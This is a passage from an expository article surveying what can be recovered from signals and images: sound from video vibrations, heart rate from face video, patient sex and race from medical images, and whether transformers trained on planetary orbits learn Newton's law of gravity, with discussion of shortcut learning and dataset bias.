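Most of the speech experiments filmed a bag of chips at 2,200 frames a second, which allows recovery of frequencies up to 1,100 Hz. Six recovered sentences scored between 0.59 and 0.77 on a standard intelligibility scale from 0 to 1. Recordings from a laser vibrometer, which measures vibration from reflected laser light and needed reflective tape on the bag, scored between 0.68 and 0.76 when sampled at the same rate. In another test, the camera filmed through soundproof glass from three to four metres away, with the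 bag lit only by the sun, and the recovered speech was noisy but comprehensible.

The method recovered almost nothing from a brick, which is too heavy and rigid to move much. High frequencies came out weak from nearly every object because they cause smaller movements. Filming at 20,000 frames a second captured more of them, but the shorter exposures made each frame noisier. Speech recovered from a tissue box and a foil container was hard to understand, though its pitch was clear enough to distinguish male from female speakers. Most of the test sounds were loud, between 80 and 110 decibels. More distant objects need a stronger lens.

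Later work has improved both the processing and the recording. In *Local Visual Microphones*, Shabani, Samadfam and Sadeghi (2018) found that different parts of an object vibrate differently and at slightly different times, and they combined the signals from these parts more carefully to get clearer sound. *Hearing the Room Through the Shape of the Drum* (2026) describes systems that illuminate a surface with a laser and film the speckled reflection, which is far more sensitive to small vibrations than the surface's visible texture. Other systems use event cameras, which record brightness changes at each pixel instead of taking whole frames. In *EvMic*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2025) designed a new way to process event-camera data, but they too projected a pattern of laser light onto the object to strengthen the signal.

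### Reading a pulse from a face

Each heartbeat pushes more blood into the vessels of the skin, and this blood absorbs more of the light falling on the skin. Remote photoplethysmography measures this change with a camera. The eye can't see the change, but a simple webcam can record it, as *An open-source remote heart rate imaging method with practical apparatus and algorithms* explains. The technique became popular after Verkruysse, Svaasand and Nelson showed in 2008 that an affordable camera and normal light were enough. Green light carries the strongest signal. According to *Photoplethysmography for demarcation of cutaneous squamous cell carcinoma*, blood absorbs green light better than red, and green light reaches deeper into the skin than blue.

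A typical hand-built method has four steps.

1. The program averages the colour of the skin pixels in each frame, which gives one value each for red, green and blue. If each of 10,000 pixels has independent noise of two brightness levels, the average has noise of only 0.02 levels.
2. It removes changes in the lighting. When a lamp brightens by 2%, all three values rise by about 2%, but a heartbeat changes green more than red. Subtracting the percentage change in red from the percentage change in green therefore cancels the lamp and keeps some of the pulse. Two standard methods, CHROM and POS, use more refined combinations of the three colours.
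3. It discards frequencies that a heart is unlikely to have, for instance those outside 0.7 to 3 Hz.
4. It splits what remains into its component frequencies with a Fourier transform and takes the strongest. A peak at 1.2 Hz means 72 beats per minute.

*Advanced signal-processing framework for remote photoplethysmography-based heart rate measurement* traces this sequence to Poh and colleagues in 2010. For the second step, they used independent component analysis (ICA), a general statistical method for separating mixed signals.

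Movement is harder to remove than a change of lighting because it often falls within the same range of frequencies as the pulse. A cyclist who pedals 80 times a minute may also nod 80 times a minute, and the strongest peak may then come from the nodding. *SAMA* (Mishra, 2026) gives less weight to frequencies that also appear in the movement of the picture, the outline of the skin area or the brightness of the background, none of which should contain a pulse. The method also combines POS with CHROM and assumes that heart rate changes gradually. Without the correction for movement and background, its average error over five datasets rose from 4.40 to 5.01 beats per minute. But if the cyclist's heart also beats 80 times a minute, the correction will weaken the pulse along with the nodding.

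### Hand-built methods and trained networks

A neural network can learn to estimate pulse directly from pixels, but the usual training needs every video labeled with a simultaneous reading from a sensor on the body. In two popular datasets, UBFC-rPPG and PURE, a pulse oximeter on the finger took these readings 60 times a second. Both datasets are small. *Rhythm-Structured Predictive Learning for Remote Photoplethysmography* (2026) lists 42 videos in UBFC-rPPG and 60 videos of only 10 people in PURE.

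The table gives the average errors Mishra reports, in beats per minute. "Green only" uses the green channel without the second step. Mishra took the figures for networks from other publications, which prepared the videos differently and sometimes used different recordings, so only the first three columns of errors are directly comparable.

| Dataset | Green only | POS | SAMA | Published networks |
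|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBFC-rPPG | 7.21 | 3.12 | 1.92 | 0.89 to 2.07 (trained on PURE) |
| PURE | 7.64 | 2.01 | 1.14 | 0.97 to 12.92 (trained on UBFC-rPPG) |
| SUMS (recovery from exercise) | 8.73 | 1.85 | 2.08 | below 0.5 (trained on other people in SUMS) |
| M3PD (heart patients, handheld phone) | 17.53 | 10.46 | 8.37 | 15.5 to 28.2 (face video only) |

Networks do best on videos like those they were trained on. On PURE, networks trained on the same dataset have errors of 0.2 to 0.3, while those trained on UBFC-rPPG range from excellent to useless. Mishra also trained a model to pick out the pulse frequency, each time training on four datasets and testing on the fifth. On whole videos, it did worse than the untrained method on all five datasets, which Mishra attributes to the training set of 111 people being too small and varied.

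However, a network can perform well on datasets it wasn't trained on. *CodePhys* (2025) describes a network that had an error of 0.58 on UBFC-rPPG and 0.70 on PURE, each time after training on two other datasets. CHROM had errors of 3.10 and 3.82 in the same comparison.

Small differences between such figures mean little. The paper on CodePhys reports an error of 22.3 for POS on PURE, about eleven times Mishra's figure for the same method and dataset. Scoring rules also vary. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Reliability of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for RhythmFormer Remote Photoplethysmography* (2026) describes one convention that takes a single heart rate from each test sample and another that averages three ten-second clips. Mishra calculated that even a method given the true heart rate at every second would have an error of 1.2 to 1.6 on four of the five datasets, because the heart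 rate drifts during a recording and the usual scoring reduces it to one number.

A program can also have a moderate average error without reading the pulse, because if most people in a test have similar heart rates, always giving a typical rate will seldom be far off. The correlation between estimated and true rates is a useful check. For SAMA it was 0.98 on UBFC-rPPG but only 0.49 on the heart patients. *M3PD Dataset* (2025), which introduced the patient videos, found that existing methods did poorly on faces, and got better results by adding video of a fingertip from the phone's rear camera.

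### Loss by compression

Most video formats save space by discarding detail that viewers are unlikely to notice, which can include the signal of a pulse. According to Ben Ahmed (2026), in *Spatial Artifact Coherence Determines Codec Robustness in Patch-Based rPPG*, videos in the UBFC-rPPG dataset use about 218,000 kilobits a second, while the cameras in telehealth and intensive care use 85 to 1,500. By the data processing inequality, no later program can restore the information that compression has removed.

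Compression does not always remove the signal. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, notes that its visual microphone results came from videos compressed as Motion JPEG. Compression can also leave the signal in place but add errors that defeat a particular method. Ben Ahmed used 11 versions of videos of 280 people, from the originals to heavily compressed copies, to test methods that combine four patches of the face. With most formats, the errors differed from patch to patch, so combining patches reduced them. With the older MPEG-4 format, the errors rose and fell together across the face, so averaging could not remove them. Raising the data rate from 85 to 500 kilobits a second did not help.

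The patch methods beat CHROM in 84 to 90% of comparisons on video in the other formats, but in only 61% on MPEG-4 video. On UBFC-rPPG videos converted to MPEG-4, all but one of the patch methods had errors 5 to 12 beats per minute larger than CHROM's. CHROM used the same compressed files, so at least some of the lost accuracy was due to the methods and not to missing information. Ben Ahmed, who works for a company and designed the patch methods, argues that networks trained on uncompressed video will have a similar problem because their training data contains no compression errors, but the study did not test any networks.

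The CodePhys network's error rose to 6.04 on a third dataset, COHFACE, whose video is heavily compressed. That was roughly ten times its error on the other two datasets. CHROM's error on COHFACE was 7.80. These figures alone cannot separate the pulse information destroyed by compression from what the network missed because the videos were unfamiliar. Training on similar compressed video, with finger readings as labels, would be a better test. A drop in error would show that the information had survived, but without one the question would remain open, because training can fail for other reasons, as it did with parity.

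### Skin tone and narrow training data

Pulse measurement is less accurate on darker skin because melanin makes the signal harder for cameras to detect. *CardiacMamba* (2025) compared the errors on light and dark skin and found a gap of 4.42 beats per minute for ICA, 4.97 for CHROM and 2.22 for a trained network called PhysNet. ICA is not trained on other people's faces, so unrepresentative training data cannot explain its gap. PhysNet's smaller gap suggests the video still held information that the hand-built methods missed. Adding radar, which does not depend on skin colour, reduced the gap to 0.26.

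The largest test so far comes from Google. *Towards passive heart health monitoring via smartphone camera* (Teasley and Poh, 2026) describes a network that estimates heart rate from eight-second video clips recorded when people unlock their phones. The researchers collected over 350,000 clips from nearly 700 people, at least a third of whom had dark skin, and used electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, as labels. In everyday use by 101 people who were not in the training data, the average error was 6.09%, or about four beats per minute at a heart rate of 70. The error was 5.04% for people with light skin, 5.12% for medium skin and 7.84% for dark skin.

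Google also ran 15 leading published models on the same clips, and none had an error below 10% for all three groups. The clips therefore held information that those models failed to extract. The comparison does not show whether Google's network did better because of broader training data or a better design.

The 6.09% covers only readings for which the network's confidence was high enough, and it produced these less often for medium skin than for light skin, and least often for dark skin. Comparing errors alone therefore understates the difference between the groups. Discarding doubtful readings also improves the accuracy of hand-built methods. When Mishra withheld the least confident fifth of ten-second readings, the average error fell from 4.06 to 2.33 beats per minute.

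Many smaller studies do not help determine how much of the gap is due to the camera. *Validity and Reliability of the Heart Rate Matching Task* admitted only white participants to its webcam experiment because the technique works poorly on darker skin. *Validation of web-based remote photoplethysmography for heart rate measurement* found strong overall agreement with electrocardiograms, but had no participants with darker skin. Public datasets often lack usable skin tone labels. *Demographic bias in public remote photoplethysmography datasets* had to guess skin tones from descriptions such as "White" or "Asian", and some datasets lacked even those.

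Mishra found that ordinary video does not show skin tone reliably enough to sort people into groups, so researchers cannot use the videos to fill in the missing labels. Skin colour is visible to the eye, unlike a pulse, but without a colour reference in the picture, darker skin in bright light can produce the same pixel values as lighter skin in dim light.

Teasley and Poh suggest adjusting the camera's exposure or trying again when readings fail on dark skin. Either would give the network a new recording, which is the only remedy if the original clip did not capture the pulse.

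## A patient's sex and race read from medical images

The engineers who recovered a pulse from video already knew that each heartbeat changes the colour of the skin. Researchers working with medical images have found information that no specialist had noticed, without any theory of where to look. Hospitals and health surveys record many facts about each patient, and a researcher can use any of these facts as a label, train a network to predict it from the images, and test the network on new patients.

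### Sex and age from the retina

Doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for damage from diabetes and other diseases. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on such photographs from 284,335 patients. About 48,000 of the patients were volunteers in UK Biobank, a British health study, and the rest came from EyePACS, an American service that screens people for diabetic eye disease. The researchers tested the networks on another 12,026 patients from UK Biobank and 999 from EyePACS.

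The networks distinguished men from women with an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.97 in both groups. The AUC here is the probability that a randomly chosen man gets a higher score for being male than a randomly chosen woman, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In UK Biobank, the networks' age estimates were off by an average of 3.26 years, compared with 7.06 years for always guessing the average age.

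*AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites experimental evidence that ophthalmologists cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph better than chance. Poplin and colleagues did not test ophthalmologists on this task.

Other predictions were much weaker. The networks accounted for 74% of the variation in age in UK Biobank, but only 36% of the variation in systolic blood pressure and 13% in body mass index. Blood pressure tends to rise with age, so a network that could only estimate age would predict blood pressure better than guessing the same value for everyone. The same problem affects predictions of which patients would have a heart attack or similar event within five years. The photographs gave an AUC of 0.70, but age alone gave 0.66, and the test group had only 150 such events.

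The evidence that the eye itself differs by sex is stronger. UK Biobank took its retinal photographs with one model of camera, so differences in equipment probably don't explain the result. *The German National Cohort*, a separate health study, later got similar results for age, sex and blood pressure from its own photographs.

It is still unclear what the difference is, and *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* describes the features behind sex prediction as still elusive. Poplin and colleagues made heat maps of the areas that influenced each prediction, and ophthalmologists found that the maps for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But the maps came from smaller, less accurate networks than those used for the main results, and they locate a cue without identifying it. In experiments on glaucoma,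 an eye disease, *Mask of Truth* showed that a heat map can highlight the right part of the eye even though the network may be using the wrong feature there.

### Race from X-rays and scans

Many radiologists assumed that they could not tell a patient's race from an X-ray. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) tested whether networks could. The researchers defined race as a social category and labelled the images with the race patients reported. They used three collections of chest X-rays, with about 680,000 images of 209,000 people, and smaller collections of CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of hands and necks.

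Neural networks identified patients as Asian, Black or White from chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, and 0.91 to 0.98 when tested on X-rays from a different hospital system. The AUC was 0.96 for CT scans, or 0.87 to 0.90 for scans from elsewhere, and 0.81 for mammograms. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* later compared a general-purpose chest X-ray model with board-certified radiologists and found that the model encoded significantly more about race than the radiologists could recognise.

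Gichoya and colleagues tested the obvious explanations by trying to predict race from the suspected factors without images, and by testing image networks after removing those factors.

| Suspected factor | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | These two facts alone | 0.61 |
| Disease | Diagnoses alone | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Disease | X-rays of patients with no findings | 0.91 to 0.95 |
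| Bone density | X-rays with the brightest pixels clipped | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Age, sex, disease and body size | All of them together | 0.64 to 0.65 |

None of these factors, as recorded, explains the result, but the records are coarse. The diagnoses came as 14 labels, which leave out how severe a disease was. The researchers acknowledge that the clipping may also have left some bone visible. After training on data in which diseases were equally distributed, the AUC was only 0.75, which fits their conclusion less well. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, so a smaller training set may partly explain the drop.

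The researchers then trained new networks on degraded X-rays, some on images with only coarse structure and others on images with only fine detail. Both kinds of network kept high accuracy over a wide range of settings. Even radiologists could not recognize some of the fine-detail images as X-rays. By the data processing inequality, the original images must have contained information about race at both scales. The AUC stayed above 0.95 when the images were shrunk to 160 by 160 pixels, and accuracy was better than chance even at 4 by 4 pixels.

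Blurred images gave an AUC of only 0.64 to 0.72, and noisy ones 0.74 to 0.80. But Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) report in *Reading Race*, the preprint of the same study, that they added the blur or noise only to the test images. The network had trained on clean images, so some of the drop may be due to the unfamiliar look of the test images rather than to lost information.

In another experiment in the preprint, the researchers divided each X-ray into nine squares. Blacking out any one square left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91, so a label in one corner of the film cannot be the only cue. Networks trained on a single square from the top row reached 0.87 or 0.88, but training on the middle square of the bottom row gave only 0.60. The information is therefore highly redundant, though not evenly spread across the image.

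### What the networks may be detecting

Gichoya and colleagues could not identify the cue, but later work has looked more closely at how hospitals take the images. In a standard chest X-ray, the patient stands and the beam enters from the back. For patients too ill to stand, technicians often use a portable machine, and the beam enters from the front. If patients of one race more often arrive severely ill, the direction of the beam will correlate with race. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites research in which beam direction and other recording settings contributed a great deal to race detection.

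View position alone cannot explain an AUC of 0.98. For a cue with two values, the AUC is the average of the share of one group that has the cue and the share of the other group that lacks it. View position would therefore have to separate the groups almost completely, and no plausible hospital routine would make it do that, though a combination of many weaker cues might separate them that well.

*RadDiff* (2026) presents a method that describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ. The researchers trained a network to predict race on 5,000 X-rays each from White, Asian and Black patients, then compared images of White and Asian patients that the network had classified with more than 95% confidence. They concluded that non-biological factors largely explain how well such networks predict race. This is evidence that those factors matter, but the network may not have used the differences that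 the method found. A method based on verbal descriptions may also miss cues like those in the fine-detail images, where radiologists could not recognise anything.

Gichoya and colleagues found that race prediction still worked when they restricted the data to one type of equipment or one hospital location. This is evidence against differences between machines being the main cue, but patients can be positioned differently in front of the same machine. Their tests at other hospitals have a similar limit, because all three chest X-ray collections are American and race may correlate with the circumstances of care across much of the country.

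### Two hospitals and a marker

A model can perform impressively by using a cue from outside the body, even if that cue is useless on images from elsewhere. Suppose hospitals A and B each contribute 1,000 chest X-rays, and 800 of the patients at A have pneumonia, compared with 100 at B. Each hospital uses its own style of metal letter to mark the patient's left side on the film.

A program that reads only the letter, and calls everyone at A ill and everyone at B healthy, is right about 800 patients at A and 900 at B, or 85% of the 2,000. Calling everyone healthy would be right for 55%. Eight ninths of the ill patients have A's letter and nine elevenths of the healthy ones have B's, so the AUC is also about 0.85. The usual test on held-out data would not reveal the problem, because new patients from the same two hospitals would give about the same results.

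Suppose the program is then used at hospital C, where 10% of patients have pneumonia and the technicians happen to use the same letter as A. The program calls everyone ill, and its accuracy falls to 10%. If C used B's letter instead, accuracy would be 90%, but the program would miss every case. Either way, the AUC is 0.5 because everyone at C gets the same score. The letter has about 0.40 bits of mutual information with pneumonia in the pooled data from A and B, but none within any single hospital.

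A learning system can still match the labels better by using information from the lungs, since 300 patients do not fit the rule. If everyone at A were ill and everyone at B healthy, the labels could not distinguish detecting illness from identifying the hospital that took the picture.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, found a real case with similar numbers. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health. Sorting the X-rays by hospital alone predicted pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to identify the hospital from the image was correct for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each hospital.

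A network trained to detect pneumonia on the pooled data had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The Indiana figure is uncertain because that collection had only 39 cases of pneumonia. Zech and colleagues also ran a more informative, controlled experiment, selecting patients so that the pneumonia rates at the two hospitals varied while the total number of cases stayed the same. Networks trained on data in which pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other did better on new patients from those hospitals, and worse on patients from Indiana, than a network trained on equal rates.

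### Beer, beans and knees

In 2024 Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients abstained from beer or refried beans, which a knee could hardly reveal. They used more than 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study that also recorded diet. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, the predictions were surprisingly accurate.

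The networks predicted diet from knee X-rays by relying on differences between X-ray machines and between the places where the images were taken. They were "not uncovering a hidden truth about beans or beer", the researchers said in Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. If people near one clinic eat more refried beans than people near another, anything in the image that identifies the clinic will help to predict diet. A network could even predict the year an X-ray was taken.

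A prediction that succeeds on new patients therefore proves that the images and the label are statistically dependent in that dataset, and that the network has learned to use this information. It does not prove that the information comes from the knee or any other body part in the picture. To test that, researchers have to remove the correlation between the label and other possible cues, for example by comparing patients whose pictures come from the same machine, clinic and year. Hill and his colleagues had only limited success with such corrections. When they prevented a network from learning one cue, it learned another that it had previously ignored.

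The tests on race have the same weakness, since they can rule out only the cues that someone thought to check. The evidence that sex can be read from the retina itself is stronger, because men and women at the same UK Biobank sites had their eyes photographed in the same way.

### Whether diagnostic networks use race

A network trained only to detect disease can carry information about race. Banerjee and colleagues removed the last layer of such a network and trained a new one to predict race from the remaining activations. This probe had an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. They concluded in the preprint that diagnostic networks are likely to use cues related to race in their decisions, and wrote in the published paper that the networks appear to do so. The probe does not establish this, because a network could encode race without using it, as vision-language models do with some visual details.

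*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* describes studies in which networks trained on a single disease encoded race about as strongly as a network trained only on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. General-purpose image features may therefore be enough for a probe to detect race. The paper treats the similarity as evidence that diagnostic training produced racial shortcuts only to a minor degree, if at all.

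Evidence also suggests that networks use such information. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. Networks that encoded more about age, sex and race tended to have larger differences between groups in how often they missed disease. For race, the correlation was 0.71 when the networks were detecting fluid around the lungs. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reports that networks that diagnose Alzheimer's disease from brain scans use sex and race as shortcuts, based on the resemblance between heat maps for the disease and those for sex and race. This overlap is suggestive, but a brain region could matter for both the disease and sex without the network using one as a cue for the other.

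An intervention gives better evidence than a correlation that a network uses a patient's group to diagnose disease. Yang and colleagues used adversarial training, in which a second network was trained to predict the patient's group from the first network's features, and the first was trained to diagnose disease while making that prediction fail. With ordinary training, the share of enlarged hearts that a network missed differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Adversarial training and some other methods could close this gap with about the same overall AUC. This suggests that the networks had used age, although retraining may also have changed other features.

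Gichoya and colleagues had warned that it might be impossible to make medical AI blind to race, because no reasonable degradation of the images removed the information. Adversarial training removes the information from the network's features rather than from the images, which is easier because a network can discard information that remains in the images.

Removing the information has drawbacks even where the AUC stays high. Yang and colleagues found that, among networks trained to recognise X-rays with no disease, those with more equal error rates between groups had larger differences in calibration. A network is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients to whom it gives a 30% risk are ill. Previous theoretical work shows that a network generally cannot equalise both error rates and calibration when the groups have different rates of disease. The fairer networks also had lower average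 precision, which measures how reliable their positive predictions are.

Fairness at one hospital often did not carry over to others. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and patient group, the networks that were fairer in Boston were less fair elsewhere. Another network, trained on X-rays from Stanford, had no significant gap between the sexes there, but in Boston the share of ill patients it wrongly labeled healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. On average over 42 tests at new sites, choosing the networks that encoded the least information about patients' groups gave smaller gaps than choosing those that had been fairest at their training site.

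Removing a technical cue can improve accuracy as well. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) trained a pneumonia network adversarially to ignore the direction of the beam, and the network did better at outside hospitals. A simpler method is to randomly vary the training images, for instance by rotating or cropping them. *Drop the shortcuts* found that this made race harder to detect and diagnosis fairer.

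The direction of the beam does not cause pneumonia, so a network loses nothing medically relevant by ignoring it. Sex, however, directly affects the risk of some diseases, such as breast cancer. Yang and colleagues argue that in such cases a network should rely on sex only as much as its true causal effect warrants. Images and diagnoses alone do not show how large that effect is.

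## The law of gravity from the recorded positions of planets

Nobody could fully identify the cues that the medical networks relied on, but physicists know the law that governs planetary orbits. Researchers can therefore check whether a network that predicts orbits well has learned Newton's law of gravity or uses some other method.

### Extracting the law by hand

Planets at different distances from the Sun can show how gravity changes with distance, which three frames of a falling apple could not. Suppose the units are such that GM, the gravitational constant times the Sun's mass, equals 1, and that someone records a planet's position every 0.2 units of time. On a circular orbit of radius 1 around the Sun at (0, 0), three successive positions are

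(0.980067, −0.198669), (1, 0), (0.980067, 0.198669)

As with the apple, the acceleration is the first position plus the third minus twice the second, but here that total is divided by 0.04, the square of the time step. This gives 0.997, directly towards the Sun. On an orbit of radius 2, the positions are (1.995002, −0.141304), (2, 0) and (1.995002, 0.141304), and the acceleration is 0.250, so doubling the distance cuts the acceleration to about a quarter.

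An elongated orbit gives even more evidence. At an eccentricity of 0.8, the planet's farthest point from the Sun is nine times as distant as its nearest, so an observer can test the law over an 81-fold range of force with a single planet. The law is therefore easy to extract from precise positions, at least for someone who knows to calculate accelerations.

### A transformer trained on ten million solar systems

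Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a general-purpose network would find the law of gravity by learning to predict orbits. They simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the Earth's distance from the Sun), into 7,000 bins. Each bin became a token, like the pieces of text that language models process. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next token. It had 109 million weights and was trained on 20 billion tokens.

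The transformer predicted orbits very well. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planets stay where they are. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

The transformer could predict orbits accurately without having found Newton's law, since Kepler described the orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. Vafa and colleagues therefore developed the *inductive bias probe*, which tests how a network generalises from a few examples. In Newton's mechanics, a planet's future motion is determined by its current state, meaning the positions, velocities and masses of the planet and its sun. If the transformer relies on this state, it should easily learn other quantities that depend on it. The test has five steps.

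1. The researchers create 100 small datasets. Each has 100 examples, labelled with a different random linear function of the state.
2. They fine-tune a separate copy of the transformer on each dataset, which means training it a little further.
3. All 100 copies make predictions for the same new inputs.
4. For each pair of inputs, the researchers measure how similar the predictions are across the copies. Two inputs with nearly the same state should get nearly the same prediction from every copy, whichever function that copy has learned.
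5. They compare these similarities with those of an "oracle", a simple model trained on the same datasets but given the true state.

The transformer did poorly. It often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

In a more direct test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on the planets of our solar system. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems, then applied symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. The formulas could combine the distance r, the planet's mass m₁ and the star's mass m₂ using addition, multiplication, inverses, exponentials, sines and cosines.

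Applied to the oracle's predictions, the search recovered the correct law, m₁m₂/r², in each of five samples of test points. For the transformer, it returned five different formulas, all wrong, including these two:

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The formulas are weak evidence for this, because all five samples came from one fine-tuned network, and a search returns a formula even if the predictions are erratic. The planets in the simulations had at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so the first formula is constant to within a few parts in a million, which means the search found essentially no dependence on distance or mass in that sample. A safer conclusion is that the predictions did not follow any simple law.

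The same paper suggests why prediction can succeed without the full state. The researchers trained networks to predict the next move from transcripts of Othello, a board game, and nearly all the predicted moves were legal. When they fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the reconstructed board frequently still allowed the same legal moves as the real one. If two boards allow the same moves, distinguishing them does little to help a network whose only task is to predict a legal move. Learning to predict moves still taught the networks a lot about the board. After further training to identify which player had more pieces, a transformer that had first learned to predict moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that had not.

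### Whether positions determine a planet's mass

The gravitational force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but its acceleration does not. Dividing the force, Gm₁m₂/r², by the planet's mass, m₁, leaves Gm₂/r², so a heavy planet and a light one can follow the same orbit. A planet's mass can be inferred only from its pull on other bodies, and Vafa and colleagues left out the pull between planets and treated the star's movement as negligible. Although the planets' masses varied by a factor of 10,000 in their main simulations, the positions contain almost no information about those masses, so even a perfect reasoner could not have calculated the force from the positions alone.

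The paper deals with this problem in three ways. In the test on our solar system, the researchers rescaled the forces so that the largest force on each planet was 1, which removes the mass. The positions then determine how the force changes along the orbit, but the transformer still failed.

In the test on 10,000 systems, the training data included two points with known forces from each test orbit. Multiplying either force by the square of the distance gives Gm₁m₂, and the inverse-square law then gives the force everywhere else on the orbit. The forces can therefore be calculated in principle, but the transformer has to learn the law, store each orbit's constant and identify the orbit later. The oracle received the masses directly, so its success does not show that a system could predict the forces from positions alone.

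The third check is the most convincing. Vafa and colleagues trained another transformer on 10 million pairs of bodies with more similar masses, both circling their common centre of mass. Apart from rounding, the positions now determine both masses, because the bodies' distances from the centre give the ratio of the masses and their accelerations give the sum. The results were nearly identical, and symbolic regression gave m₁/eʳ, so missing information about mass is unlikely to be the main reason for the failure.

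The paper also tested three language models that were current in 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions from an orbit and the force at ten of them, but was not told that these numbers were forces. Most of their predictions for the other positions were poor. In the published example, multiplying any of the given forces by the square of the distance gives about 0.0212, so ten forces were more than enough to determine the rest.

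### Ellipses and forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the network's design, starting with the 7,000 bins. Each bin starts as a random list of 768 numbers, so neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than bins on opposite sides of the solar system, and the transformer has to learn their layout from data. A linear probe on the original transformer's bins recovered their coordinates with an R² of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. For bins spread evenly over 100 AU, this means a typical error of about 11 AU, or roughly twice Jupiter's distance from the Sun.

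The transformer predicted positions far more accurately than that, so it must have had more precise information in some less accessible form. Liu and colleagues accept that the map might be stored nonlinearly, but argue that a network can't calculate the force without reliable distances.

The bins, each about 0.014 AU wide, also make the calculation much harder to do by hand. For a planet at the Earth's distance from a star like the Sun, the second difference of three weekly positions is also about 0.014 AU, so rounding errors can exceed it. At ten times that distance, the second difference is a hundred times smaller. Anyone working from the transformer's weekly data would have to combine many positions to measure the acceleration.

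In smaller experiments on simple waves, Liu and colleagues found that the map's error, 1 − R², was roughly proportional to V^1.33/D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to produce an equally good map.

They then gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, without bins. To predict a whole orbit, the network had to use its own predictions as inputs, so small errors grew until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training largely solved this, because the network learned to make good predictions from slightly wrong inputs. With the best settings for each method, this network predicted orbits better than one with bins, whatever the amount of training data.

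What the network learned depended on how many past positions it received. The table shows how well linear probes recovered two kinds of quantity from its activations, measured by R².

| Positions received | Size, shape and direction of the ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

When the network was given only two of a planet's positions, it calculated something very close to Newton's force, but when it was given a long history of positions, it fitted an ellipse and continued it, which is closer to Kepler's method.

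A long history of positions favours curve-fitting over Newton's method because fitting a curve averages out the errors in the positions. Newton's method predicts the next position by doubling the current one, subtracting the previous one, and adding a correction for the acceleration. If each position has an independent error of size σ, the first two operations alone produce an error of about 2.2σ. An ellipse around a fixed sun has only a few unknowns, such as its size, elongation and direction. A hundred positions determine these well enough that the fitted curve's error is typically a fraction of σ. Liu and colleagues found that longer histories gave more accurate predictions, so the training objective rewarded the ellipses.

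Using forces also would not have improved the network's predictions on this data. A single planet orbiting a fixed sun moves in an exact ellipse, so the two methods predict the same orbit. Their predictions would differ if a second heavy planet pulled the first one off its ellipse, but the simulations included no such pulls.

Shortening the history to two positions would probably not fix the original transformer. It works here because Liu and colleagues set GM to 1 in every simulation, so the acceleration at a given position is always the same. In the earlier simulations, the stars' masses varied by a factor of ten. Two positions give a planet's velocity but not the strength of its star's pull, so the network would need at least a third position.

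### Whether the transformer had encoded the force

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the original transformer's activations encoded the force and that fine-tuning destroyed this information. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and used a linear probe to read the force from its activations. On 50 test sets outside the range of the training data, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions and 0.05 for the network after full fine-tuning.

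They think the fine-tuning data was too narrow. Every star in it had the mass of the Sun, and after fine-tuning, the activations contained less information about a planet's speed and its distance from the star. On this account, the network had encoded the force without using it, and the fine-tuning meant to make the network use this information erased it.

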